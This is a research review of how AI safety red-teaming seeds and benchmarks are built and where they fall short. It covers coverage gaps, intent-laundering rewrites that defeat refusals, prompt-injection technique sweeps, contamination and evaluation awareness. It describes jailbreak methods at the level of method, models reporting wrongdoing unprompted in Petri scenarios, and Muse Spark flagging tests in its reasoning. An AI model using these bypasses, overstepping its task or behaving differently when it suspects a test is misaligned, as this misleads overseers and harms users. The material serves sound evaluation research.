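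Damianakis and Psounis also explain why gaps in coverage make a model look safer than it is. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks of class $c$. An evaluator who tests only the classes in a set $S$, out of all classes $C$, measures

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in C}R_c,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $S$ contains a class on which the model does worst. In figures they cite from Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

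### How public sets differ in emphasis

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five public sets: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and ALERT were not among them. The researchers turned each prompt into an embedding, compressed the embeddings to points on a two-dimensional map, and used a standard algorithm to sort the points into clusters. To measure how well the clusters separate, they used the silhouette score. For a point $i$ it is

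$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))},$$

where $a(i)$ is the average distance to the other points in the same cluster and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that a point sits well inside its own cluster, and a score near 0 means that it lies on a border.

The team chose six clusters, with an average silhouette score of 0.472. GPT-4 labelled them from sample prompts, using hazard names such as self-harm, privacy, illegal weapons and criminal planning. Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. An evaluator who used only one of these sets would therefore test some hazards much more heavily than others, and adding a second set could help more than adding more prompts from the first.

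The silhouette score measures how well the clusters are separated, not how much the benchmarks differ. Five benchmarks with identical contents could produce the same score. The researchers also chose their settings partly because those settings gave high scores. Six clusters are too few to count distinct intents, since the self-harm cluster could hold hundreds of different requests or many versions of a few.

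Prompt length may explain part of the pattern. Gretel's set and WildGuardMix, the two with the most distinctive emphasis, had median prompt lengths above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three sets. Bennion and colleagues treat length as a possible confound because long prompts may reflect different data collection methods as well as different views of harm.

### Languages other than English

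The gaps are larger in other languages. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. The audit covers both training data and benchmarks, including a French translation of ALERT. It examines each language within a dataset separately, 25 cases in all, because a dataset described as covering many languages can contain very little data in one of them.

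This table summarises what they found. "Native" material is text that people wrote in the language, as opposed to a translation:

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
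| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

More data for a language does not always mean wider coverage. Swahili has native material on misinformation because researchers collected posts about an election, while French has only translations.

Even this table overstates how much a seed pool could use. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili material consists of social media posts and other passages with labels such as "hate" or "abusive". These can help train a classifier, but they are not requests that an evaluator can send to a model. The main exceptions are some Swahili fraud tasks for AI agents and a set of 14 Hausa probes about violence against individuals. The Hausa probes drew refusals about 40% of the time, compared with about 90% for their English counterparts. The sample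 is small, but the difference is large, and an English-only pool could not have exposed it.

Translating English seeds is the obvious remedy, but translation quality varies. One project used the same process to translate into Hausa and Swahili, with a minimum quality score of 70. Its policy documents scored 93 in Swahili and 66 in Hausa, and the project still released both. Even good translations can miss local euphemisms, which Onuoha and colleagues consider especially important for self-harm and sexual content.

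Testing languages and forms of interaction separately can miss failures too. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, who found that recent models had largely learned to resist single harmful messages translated into less common languages. Multi-turn conversations in the same languages still drew harmful replies 42% to 71% of the time. A pool with translated single messages and English conversations, such as those in MultiBreak, would not test multi-turn conversations in those languages.

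### Petri's hand-written seeds

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, in October 2025 with 111 hand-written seeds. A Petri seed is a short instruction to an auditor model. The auditor invents a user and a setting, talks to the target model over many turns and simulates any tools the target uses. A judge then scores the transcript.

The hand-written seeds test for cooperation with harmful requests, the main subject of HarmBench and ALERT. They also test for deception, flattery, encouragement of delusions, subversion of human oversight, resistance to shutdown, power-seeking, and following the letter of a task but not its intent.

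In one group of scenarios, the target model has a routine job, such as summarising documents, and evidence of its employer's wrongdoing is hidden in the files. Several models tried to report the wrongdoing without being told to, and some did so even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Nobody in these scenarios asks for anything harmful, so no collection of harmful requests would have exposed this behaviour.

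Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new seeds cover situations such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. The team brainstorms a wide range of behaviours, drafts seeds for the promising ones, tries them on a few models, and revises them after reading the transcripts. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, later took over Petri's development from Anthropic, and its *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions on which the judge can score each transcript. An evaluation's coverage depends on what its judge looks for as well as on its seeds. With Petri's judge, a seed about flattery can also reveal deception, whereas HarmBench's judge looks only for the requested behaviour.

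Petri covers a broad range of behaviours, but in less depth. Anthropic said at release that its 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases. It also warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly draw out each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". ALERT's overall score likewise depends on its mix of prompts.

A seed for a behaviour does not guarantee that the target model faces the intended test. When Anthropic rewrote some seeds to make them more realistic, opportunities for misconduct came later in the conversation and were less obvious. Some target models missed them and so never faced the choice the seed was meant to present. Replaying a direct request avoids this problem because the target always receives the request.

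Programs can write some of the seeds. In one small pilot, an evolutionary search produced 15 Petri seeds intended to make the model Kimi K2 deceive its user, and the testers compared them with 15 of Petri's originals. Four of the evolved seeds and five of the originals worked. The 95% confidence intervals are about 8% to 55% and 12% to 62%, so the pilot is much too small to show that the two kinds are equally good. The search had also tuned its seeds on Kimi K2, which should have given them an advantage. The pilot's main comparison counted successes rather than different kinds of deception, so it provides little evidence about coverage.

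### How a starting seed confines a search

If every adapted test must keep its seed's intent, the tests can cover techniques, languages and forms of interaction that the pool lacks, but not new intents. CART does not enforce this rule, which is partly why it reached capabilities that replay had not tested.

Damianakis and Psounis measured how strongly a search's starting point affects the techniques it finds. They attacked an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the agent encounters planted instructions while doing a user's task. Their seed was AgentDojo's attack template, so it resembles the seeds in GPTFuzzer more than the harmful requests in HarmBench.

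The comparison covered two strategies, each with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The first kept rewriting the template. The second tried the template once, wrote an attack for each of 132 sub-techniques in a published taxonomy, and then rewrote each failed attack up to three times. Both stopped at the first success in a scenario.

| | Rewriting the seed | Sweeping the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a successful attack | 67.0% | 42.9% |
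| Techniques that worked, out of 34 | 20 | 31 |
| Techniques that had worked by attempt 100 | 20 | 24 |

Rewriting a strong seed succeeded in about 230 more scenarios than the sweep but found 11 fewer techniques. 99% of the rewriting successes kept one of the seed's techniques, and rewriting found no new techniques after attempt 100.

The sweep had an advantage because it took its instructions from the same taxonomy that the researchers used to count techniques. To reduce this bias, they labelled each successful attack from its text alone, ignoring the intended technique. They also used embeddings, which do not depend on the taxonomy, to compare the sweep with three other attack systems. The sweep's attacks were the most varied in scenarios that the original template could not break, but not across all scenarios.

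This trade-off disappeared when the seed was weak. On IPI Arena, which has 41 scenarios, the same template broke none on its own. Rewriting it broke 12, while the sweep broke 14 and succeeded with a wider range of techniques. The difference is small, but a search that starts from a poor seed may find fewer failures and fewer kinds of failure.

#### Generating tests without benchmark seeds

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) used no seed set in *AutoRed*. They gave a language model a short description of a person, such as an engineer, and asked it to write a question from that person that might draw a harmful answer. Six small models answered an initial batch, and each question scored one point for every unsafe reply. The researchers trained a classifier to predict these scores, used it to filter a much larger batch, and had the language model rewrite low-scoring questions.

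They measured variety as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of prompts:

$$D=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(h_i,h_i')$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts in pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. AutoRed's two datasets scored 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.29 to 0.67 for prompts from five seed-based methods.

This difference does not show that AutoRed covers more harms. Some of the seed-based methods put long, similar templates around every request, which gives different requests similar embeddings. AutoRed's descriptions have the opposite effect, because questions from a pharmacist and a builder have different embeddings even if they could lead to the same harm.

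AutoRed also covers ambiguous requests, which HarmBench's makers deliberately removed. In one of its questions, a dog owner asks for home remedies to use instead of antibiotics. Such questions can expose careless advice, but many answers to them would not be safety failures. This may help explain why the judge rated 82% of GPT-4o's replies to a set of 820 AutoRed prompts unsafe, compared with about 1% of its replies to StrongREJECT's prompts.

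Generating prompts this way is also wasteful. AutoRed produced 100,000 questions in one experiment, and only 373 received a predicted score of 5 or 6. Without the descriptions of people, only 26 did.

Diao and colleagues then used AutoRed's harder prompts as seeds for two existing attack methods. Their text says that this consistently improved attack success rates, but their table shows lower rates in all four comparisons:

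| Method and target model | Original seeds | AutoRed seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B | 60.77% | 56.38% |
| AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B | 97.69% | 97.56% |
| CodeChameleon on Llama 2 7B | 86.54% | 73.33% |
| CodeChameleon on Vicuna 7B | 68.70% | 41.14% |

Elsewhere, the paper has 520 AutoDAN prompts, the same number as AdvBench, so that method's original seeds probably came from a public benchmark. If so, benchmark seeds did slightly better on Llama 2 and about equally well on Vicuna. But these figures measure only how often attacks worked, and a set of seeds with a lower success rate can still expose more kinds of failure.

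### What a fair comparison would need

A fair experiment would change the source of the seeds and keep everything else the same. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which is a useful example although they varied the instructions given to attackers instead of the seeds. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same attacker model then used each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks on each of five target models, or 22,500 in total.

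Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad kind of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. The attackers were models, so people might respond differently, and the main analysis measured success rates rather than coverage. Still, the results suggest that researchers who test only one team of seed writers could mistake the effect of that team's instructions for the effect of writing seeds by hand. The same problem applies to benchmarks, since one of the five sets of instructions comes from the Anthropic exercise that supplied most of ALERT's prompts.

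To compare seeds, researchers could draw 100 from public benchmarks by a published rule and ask several teams to write 100 each, giving each team different instructions and not letting them look at the benchmarks. To measure coverage, they would need lists of intents, techniques and forms of interaction that did not come from either source. Every set of seeds should go through the same test generator, target models and judge, with the same number of tests. The researchers should also report how long the writing took, because a team that downloads a benchmark avoids most of that work.

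Running each set with and without adaptation would also separate what the seeds cover from what the test generator adds. Petri's seeds would fit only the adapted condition, because they are instructions to an auditor, not messages to the target model. Lineage labels like those Zhang and colleagues use would identify tests that the generator wrote without a seed, which should not count toward either set's coverage.

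The main result should be the number of different kinds of confirmed failure, as judged by people who do not know which seeds produced them. A set that produces more failures will usually include more kinds, so it helps to compare samples of equal size as well. If a set produces $n$ failures, of which $n_i$ are of kind $i$, the expected number of kinds in a random sample of $m$ failures is

$$E(K_m)=\sum_i\left[1-\binom{n-n_i}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}\right].$$

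Suppose one set produces 100 failures, 91 of one kind and one each of nine others, while another produces 20 failures of eight kinds. The first set covers more kinds (ten versus eight), but a random sample of 20 of its failures would contain only about 2.8 kinds on average, so the second set's failures are much more varied. A developer with a fixed budget may care more about the total number of kinds, while someone deciding which set to expand should look at both the total and the number of kinds in equal-sized samples.

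The experiment would also need many repeated runs. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran two versions of an automated search five times each, changing only the random numbers behind the program's choices. Each run produced between 0 and 16 findings. One version averaged 1.8 findings with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the other 4.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0. With that much variation, researchers would need about 38 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 findings at the 5% significance level, although the paper suggests that averages settle after three or four runs.

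## Do benchmark seeds resemble real misuse?

A seed pool can cover every hazard on a list and still contain only requests that a careful wrongdoer would not write. Many benchmark requests make their harmful intent obvious, for example by naming the crime or asking how to avoid getting caught. A model may refuse such a request because of the user's aim or only because of the wording. If only the wording triggers the refusal, a user with the same aim may get an answer by rephrasing the request.

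In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) make the fullest case that wording explains most refusals. They work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. They examined the text of AdvBench and of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, then compared ten models' replies to the original requests and to rewritten versions.

### The wording of the requests

Golchin and Wetter call an openly incriminating word or phrase a triggering cue. Some cues, such as "steal", are alarming almost anywhere. Others depend on context, such as "without getting caught", where ordinary words together show that the user expects to break a rule. They listed the 40 most common words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the combined collections, and found many triggering cues in all three lists. AdvBench supplies 520 of the 720 requests, so the lists reflect AdvBench more than HarmBench.

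Golchin and Wetter object that real attackers hide their purpose, design their prompts to get past safety filters, and write prompts unlike everyday ones. The openly incriminating language in benchmark prompts conflicts with the first two properties. But they took this description of attacks from earlier research and did not compare the benchmarks with a sample of real attacks.

They also used embeddings to measure repetition, counting a request as duplicated if its similarity to another request in the collection reached a chosen threshold. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. In HarmBench, 16% of requests were duplicated, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems. Even at 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's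 requests had a near-duplicate.

Mathematics problems set a low bar for variety, since nobody expects them to be as varied as real attacks. But the comparison also puts AdvBench at a disadvantage because the formats differ. Mathematics problems are usually short stories with different characters and quantities, while AdvBench's requests are single sentences that often share an opening, which raises their similarity even when their aims differ. Harmless one-sentence requests would have been a closer match.

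This hardly matters for AdvBench, where the repetition is extreme, but it leaves the HarmBench result in doubt. Before their experiment, Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which cut AdvBench from 520 requests to 207 but removed none from HarmBench. All the HarmBench duplicates they found at 0.85 must therefore have scored below 0.9, and some may share a subject but have different aims.

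Repetition reduces how much a test can show. Kaur applies a standard correction, in which $n$ requests in groups of average size $m$ are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent requests, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. AdvBench's 520 requests form 207 groups, so $m$ is about 2.5. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 296 independent requests. If a model always treats the members of a group alike, they are worth 207.

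Golchin and Wetter also treat repetition as a sign that the requests are not unusual enough to represent attacks, but requests can closely resemble one another and still be unlike everyday prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity was about 0.18 between benchmark prompts and 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The benchmarks are clearly unlike ordinary use, but this comparison doesn't show whether they resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

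### What happened when the cues were removed

GPT-5.1 rewrote each request after seeing eight examples. It replaced the triggering cues with milder language and moved the request out of the real world, such as into a game. It was instructed to keep the harmful aim and all relevant details. If a rewrite failed, GPT-5.1 could use the failed versions to write another.

| Collection | Requests | Mean ASR, original | Mean ASR, first rewrite | Mean ASR after repeated rewriting |
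|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% (up to 3 versions) |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% (up to 5 versions) |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% (up to 4 versions) |

The first rewrite is the fairest comparison with the original, because each request gets one attempt. It raised the ASR of every model on every collection by at least 44 percentage points. Golchin and Wetter designed the method using only AdvBench and HarmBench, and they left out the 25 StrongREJECT requests that came from AdvBench. The StrongREJECT result therefore suggests that the method works on other requests too.

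The rewriting also changed which models looked safest. GPT-4o tied for the lowest rate on the original HarmBench requests, at 0.5%, and had the highest on the rewritten ones, at 89%. The rank correlation between the ten models' original and rewritten rates is about −0.1 on HarmBench, 0.2 on AdvBench and 0.4 on StrongREJECT, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same. With only ten models, none of these is clearly different from zero. A low score on blunt requests therefore did not reliably predict how a model handled disguised ones. All ten models now have successors, so the rates themselves may be out of date.

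### Does a fictional request seek the same harm?

A model that describes a crime in an imaginary world may not have helped anyone commit a real one. Golchin and Wetter therefore had GPT-4o describe the harmful goal of each original request. GPT-5.1 then judged each reply twice against that description, once for how unsafe it was and once for whether someone could apply its details in the real world with reasonable adjustments. An attack counted as successful only if the reply was both unsafe and practical. If the rewriting had lost the original goal, the reply was supposed to get a safer rating.

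The practicality check ruled out very few unsafe replies. On AdvBench, 88.16% of replies to the first rewrites were unsafe, and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical. Either nearly all the unsafe replies were usable or the judge was too lenient. Golchin and Wetter publish two replies, one about disinformation and one about stolen cars, and match each part to a real criminal practice. These examples are persuasive, but they don't show that the replies gave a criminal anything new. HarmBench at least checked some of its requests against a web search.

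Three human experts also rated 100 of the replies. The judge agreed with the majority on 90% for safety and 94% for practicality, while pairs of experts agreed on average on only 82% and 77%. When the experts split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so these averages imply splits on 27 replies for safety and 34 for practicality.

Golchin and Wetter note that the judge agreed with the majority more often than the experts agreed with one another. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority is steadier than any one expert. The average expert matched the majority on 91% of replies for safety and 89% for practicality, though each expert's own vote helped form that majority. The judge was therefore about as reliable as an expert, on questions where experts often disagree. Most replies also fell into the same class, so even a judge that always gave the more common answer might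 have scored well.

Judge error at this level could not explain the main result. If all ten disagreements about safety were safe replies mislabeled as unsafe, the success rates would fall by roughly ten points and still be many times the original rates. But GPT-5.1 both wrote the requests and judged the replies, so a judge from another developer would be a useful check.

Another problem is that the judge was given the original aim and the target model was not. A survey in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) shows how this can matter. In it, 95 people were asked whether a model should answer seven requests on subjects common in jailbreaks, each worded as an innocent person might word it. In one request, the user asks about common scams to find out whether their parents have fallen for one. A fraudster could send the same message, so a model cannot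 detect the sender's intent from the text.

If some of the rewritten requests are like this, answering them does not show that a model reacts to wording and ignores intent. Answering may still be a safety failure, because a criminal can use the answer whatever the model knew. Golchin and Wetter could have told these cases apart by showing people only the rewritten requests and asking whether a model should answer them.

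### Are the cues really the cause?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that triggering cues largely drive refusals. But their rewriting changed both the wording and the setting, and they did not test either change alone. For HarmBench, the mean success rates leave two gaps:

| | Real setting | Fictional setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cues present | 10.55% | No result |
| Cues removed | No result | 79.10% |

Fiction is itself a well-known jailbreak technique, and role-play and template attacks were the most successful group in MLCommons's tests. The missing results could show that the fictional setting caused most of the effect. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the study or an independent replication, so evidence on this point has to come from other experiments.

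Some evidence supports Golchin and Wetter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version's training data, the answers included an explicit refusal only when the request contained one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal". Each trained model then complied less often with harmless requests that contained its chosen word, while its replies to other harmless requests hardly changed. Refusal training can therefore teach a model to associate refusal with a single word.

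*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) shows that a model can respond safely to almost all plain harmful requests and still fail on most disguised ones. A version of Llama 2 7B without refusal training gave unsafe replies to 59.1% of HarmBench's plain requests and 71.0% of a set of disguised requests. Adding plain safety examples to the training cut the HarmBench rate to 1.9%, but the rate on disguised requests only fell to 57.5%. Adding disguised examples as well cut that rate to 1.7%, although those examples were produced by the same process as the test requests.

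Indirect wording can also matter without a fictional setting. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) simulated conversations with delusional users, comparing versions where they stated their plans openly with versions where they only hinted at them. The models' average score for enabling harm was 0.82 when users hinted and 0.56 when they were open. These users were vulnerable people, not attackers, so the result is only loosely comparable to misuse.

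*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Kwon sorted AdvBench requests by whether they contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms. One small model refused every request in both groups, while a weaker one refused 66% of requests with such words and 59% of those without. The gap was larger for harmless requests. The first model refused 59% of those that sounded alarming and 8% of ordinary ones, though the two sets came from different sources.

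Kwon's results show that the listed words were not necessary for a refusal, at least in these two models. They don't refute Golchin and Wetter, because an AdvBench request without those words may still state its purpose openly. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that disguising requests prevents many refusals, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from removing the cues.

### What blunt seeds are good for

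Blunt requests test whether a model meets a minimum standard, which is refusing to help someone who openly admits to planning a crime. Some models still fail, and the failure is hard to excuse. In Golchin and Wetter's study, success rates on the original HarmBench requests ranged from 0.5% to 36%, a much wider spread than the 70.5% to 89% after the first rewrite.

Passing AdvBench is also informative, but only about requests like the ones it contains. Kaur calculates that a model that would comply with 1% of such requests has only a 0.5% chance of refusing all of 520 independent ones. If AdvBench is equivalent to only 207 independent requests, the chance is about 12%.

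Replies to blunt requests are also easier to judge, because the request states what a harmful answer would contain. Some are still hard to judge, because even a blunt request can have innocent uses. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes CASE-Bench, which pairs each of 450 SORRY-Bench requests with one safe and one unsafe context and has 21 people rate each pairing. The paper reuses this data and drops only four of the 45 categories, three because context made too little difference to the ratings and one because every request in it was unsafe in any context.

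A clear aim is especially useful when a test generator rewords the request. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a system that discards rewritten requests that drift off topic or become harmless, then judges each reply against the original blunt request.

Adaptation can remove triggering cues, add a plausible setting and spread a request over several messages. It may also make a test harder to recognise as a test. But adapted tests that keep their seeds' intents cover only the aims already in the pool. Five near-duplicate seeds produce five versions of a test for the same harmful aim, and the small, innocent-looking steps that lead up to a crime remain untested if no seed includes them.

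Adaptation can also add its own style to the seeds. If a generator puts every request into a game, a developer could train a model to refuse requests about games. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a similar shortcut, in which a model whose safety training contained only harmful requests refused 54.4% of disguised harmless requests. JailbreakBench matches harmful seeds with harmless ones, so evaluators could detect such a shortcut by disguising both in the same way.

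### Seeds from real conversations

Chat logs contain real users' own wording. *WildChat* (2024) collected conversations from people who agreed to have them published in return for free access to ChatGPT. It reports that 10.46% of users' messages were toxic. However, 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. A random sample of 100 flagged messages would therefore contain only about 11 that were not sexual, whereas 90 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests are in non-sexual categories.

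Automatic flagging can also bring back the problem of obvious wording, because it tends to favour messages that are easy to recognise as unsafe. *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that the same moderation tool sometimes misses subtle unsafe prompts. Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat are also copied from the web, which creates repetition.

WildChat's users are not typical either. Its creators say many probably worked in IT or followed links from Reddit. The service required no login, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people who wanted explicit or prohibited content and people in countries where ChatGPT is banned.

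A later version has 4.8 million conversations, but nearly 95% of its users have only one, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). An evaluator can therefore rarely see whether someone returned with a better-disguised request after a refusal. Much of the traffic in that version is not conversation, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations when cleaning the data.

WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, takes only its jailbreak techniques from real users. The researchers collected flagged conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful replies from a lightly trained model. GPT-4 identified the techniques in these prompts, and language models then applied two to seven of the techniques to harmful requests written by GPT-4. The 262,000 examples are therefore synthetic, and their harmful requests are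 no more representative of real misuse than those in a benchmark.

The real prompts behind those techniques give some support to Golchin and Wetter's picture of attackers. These prompts used an average of 6.3 techniques each, compared with about two in samples from three public safety-training sets. But the researchers deliberately filtered out simple requests by keeping only prompts that worked. This would have removed blunt requests that the model refused, so the figures cannot show what share of real wrongdoers disguise what they want.

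Other projects use real conversations only for their harmless examples. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for safety classifiers from safe prompts in WildChat and unsafe prompts in the S-Eval benchmark. A classifier could do well on such a test partly by distinguishing chat messages from benchmark prompts.

For now, an evaluator can take the aims from a benchmark and learn from chat logs how people phrase requests, after checking the logs for personal details that automatic removal missed. Neither source shows how often people attempt each kind of misuse. Kaur considers a public collection of real attacks a higher priority than larger benchmarks.

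## What happens to a fixed pool once it is public?

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and ALERT have been public since 2024, so anyone training a model today can download every request in them. This can change what a score means in four ways. Benchmark prompts or close variants of them can end up in a model's training data (contamination). Developers can adjust a model, or choose between versions of it, based on its results on known prompts (tuning). Most models can come to score near the limit, so that the benchmark no longer separates them (saturation). A model can also recognise that it is probably being tested, and may behave differently as a result (evaluation awareness).

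A saturated benchmark can still give accurate scores, but they are of little use for telling which model is safer. The other three processes can make a model look safer than it is with real users. Evaluation awareness can do this even if nobody has published the prompts.

### Contamination

A model trained on a benchmark's requests paired with refusals may refuse those requests but still comply with new ones that have the same aim, in which case its score would overstate its safety. Some safety datasets also contain harmful replies. A model trained on the requests paired with such replies might become more likely to comply with them, and its score would then understate its safety. Finding benchmark prompts in training data is therefore not enough to tell which way the score is wrong.

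Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured how much three test sets overlapped with a collection of safety text, which they had built from existing datasets to train a small model of about a billion parameters. The collection contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

| Test set | Prompts also in the safety text | Share |
|---|---|---|
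| AdvBench | 2 of 520 | 0.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3 of 200 | 1.5% |
| BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 | 19.6% |

Of the 196 BeaverTails prompts, 185 were exact matches. The overlap is large because BeaverTails was also a source of the safety text. These figures describe one research collection and are not estimates of what commercial models have seen.

The effect of an overlap on a score depends on its size and on how differently the model treats the prompts it has seen. If a share $q$ of the prompts was in the training data, and the model refuses a share $r_{\text{seen}}$ of those and $r_{\text{new}}$ of the others, its refusal rate is too high by

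$$q\,(r_{\text{seen}}-r_{\text{new}}).$$

Suppose a model refuses every request it has seen and 80% of the rest. With the BeaverTails overlap, its measured refusal rate would be about 3.9 percentage points too high. With the AdvBench overlap, the error would be less than 0.1 points. If the model refuses seen and unseen requests at the same rate, the overlap causes no error, whatever its size. A search for matching text misses paraphrases. AdvBench also has so many near-duplicates that training on a few of its requests could affect the answers to many others.

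The small model's results show how hard it is to infer an effect from an overlap. After instruction training, the small model, which had been trained on safety text, refused 88.2% of the harmful requests, while an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5%. A difference appeared only after both models were trained further for helpfulness, when the refusal rate fell by 24.0 points in the model trained on safety text and by 32.2 points in the other.

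Lu and colleagues calculated that advantage after removing the overlapping prompts. With those prompts included, it was 9.1 points, and ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference between the two figures. The safety text clearly affected later refusals, but most of the effect did not depend on the model having seen the test prompts. This model also refused more harmless requests.

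A better test of contamination would compare how often a model refuses prompts that were in its training data with how often it refuses new prompts of equal difficulty. Outsiders cannot tell which prompts most commercial models were trained on because the training data is private.

### Tuning to known prompts

Developers can fit a model to a benchmark without training on its prompts, by running the benchmark after each change and keeping the version that scores best. Suppose ten versions of a model would each refuse 90% of requests like those in a 100-request benchmark, and their scores vary independently around that rate. The best of the ten scores would average about 94%, although no version is safer than another. This overestimate grows with more versions or a smaller benchmark.

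McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. Two of these are that developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times and that they can build its judge into their product. The product could then withhold every reply that the judge calls unsafe. It would get a perfect score on the benchmark, but users would still receive every unsafe reply that the judge misses.

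This list comes from the benchmarks' documentation, so it is evidence that developers have the opportunity, but not that any have taken it. HarmBench and JailbreakBench prohibit some kinds of tuning, but both publish their prompts and judges, so the rules depend on people following them.

If a model scores lower on new prompts than on public ones, it may have been tuned to the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by writing one large set of prompts, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. A model that later does clearly better on the public half was probably tuned to those prompts or had them in its training data.

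### Saturation

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that the mean score on widely used safety tests had reached at least 99% in one evaluation framework and 97.5% in another. When scores are close to 100%, it takes far more prompts to tell two models apart. An evaluator needs about 200 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true refusal rates of 80% and 90% at the 5% significance level, and about 2,300 if the rates are 98% and 99%. That one-point gap may matter, since a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests complies with twice as many as one that refuses 99%.

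Saturation depends on which models an evaluator compares. In the RainbowPlus tests, HarmBench's unchanged requests separated the ten small open models well, but they may be of little use for choosing between two leading commercial models.

Deniz and colleagues argue that saturation can hide real problems. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the safety scores of the models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters differed by only 1.1 points on the old tests. On newly generated prompts, the small model scored 93.8% and the large one 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points. Saturation may account for only part of this contrast, because the new prompts were selected partly for disagreement among other models, which tends to widen gaps, and the old score was an average over nine different tests. The large model's result on the new prompts is still worth investigating.

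### Evaluation awareness

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the request looks like a test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, has unusually detailed figures on this. Meta used a language model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for any sign that it suspected an evaluation. The report's summary gives a rate of 19.8% on publicly available benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones. Its detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, and the results for individual tests fit this lower pair better:

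| Test | Public? | What it tests | Replies with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Yes | Deception | 35.8% |
| DeceptionBench, multi-turn | Yes | Deception in longer conversations | 35.6% |
| ImpossibleBench | Yes | Cheating on impossible tasks | 12.0% |
| AbstentionBench | Yes | Declining questions that have no supported answer | 8.5% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Yes | Inventing details of an absent image | 7.0% |
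| IHEval | Yes | Handling conflicting instructions | 6.8% |
| Underspecified Intent | No | Interpreting ambiguous requests | 2.2% |
| Underlying User Intent | No | Spotting a purpose that differs from the stated one | 0.4% |
| Sycophancy | No | Flattery and excessive agreement | 0.2% |

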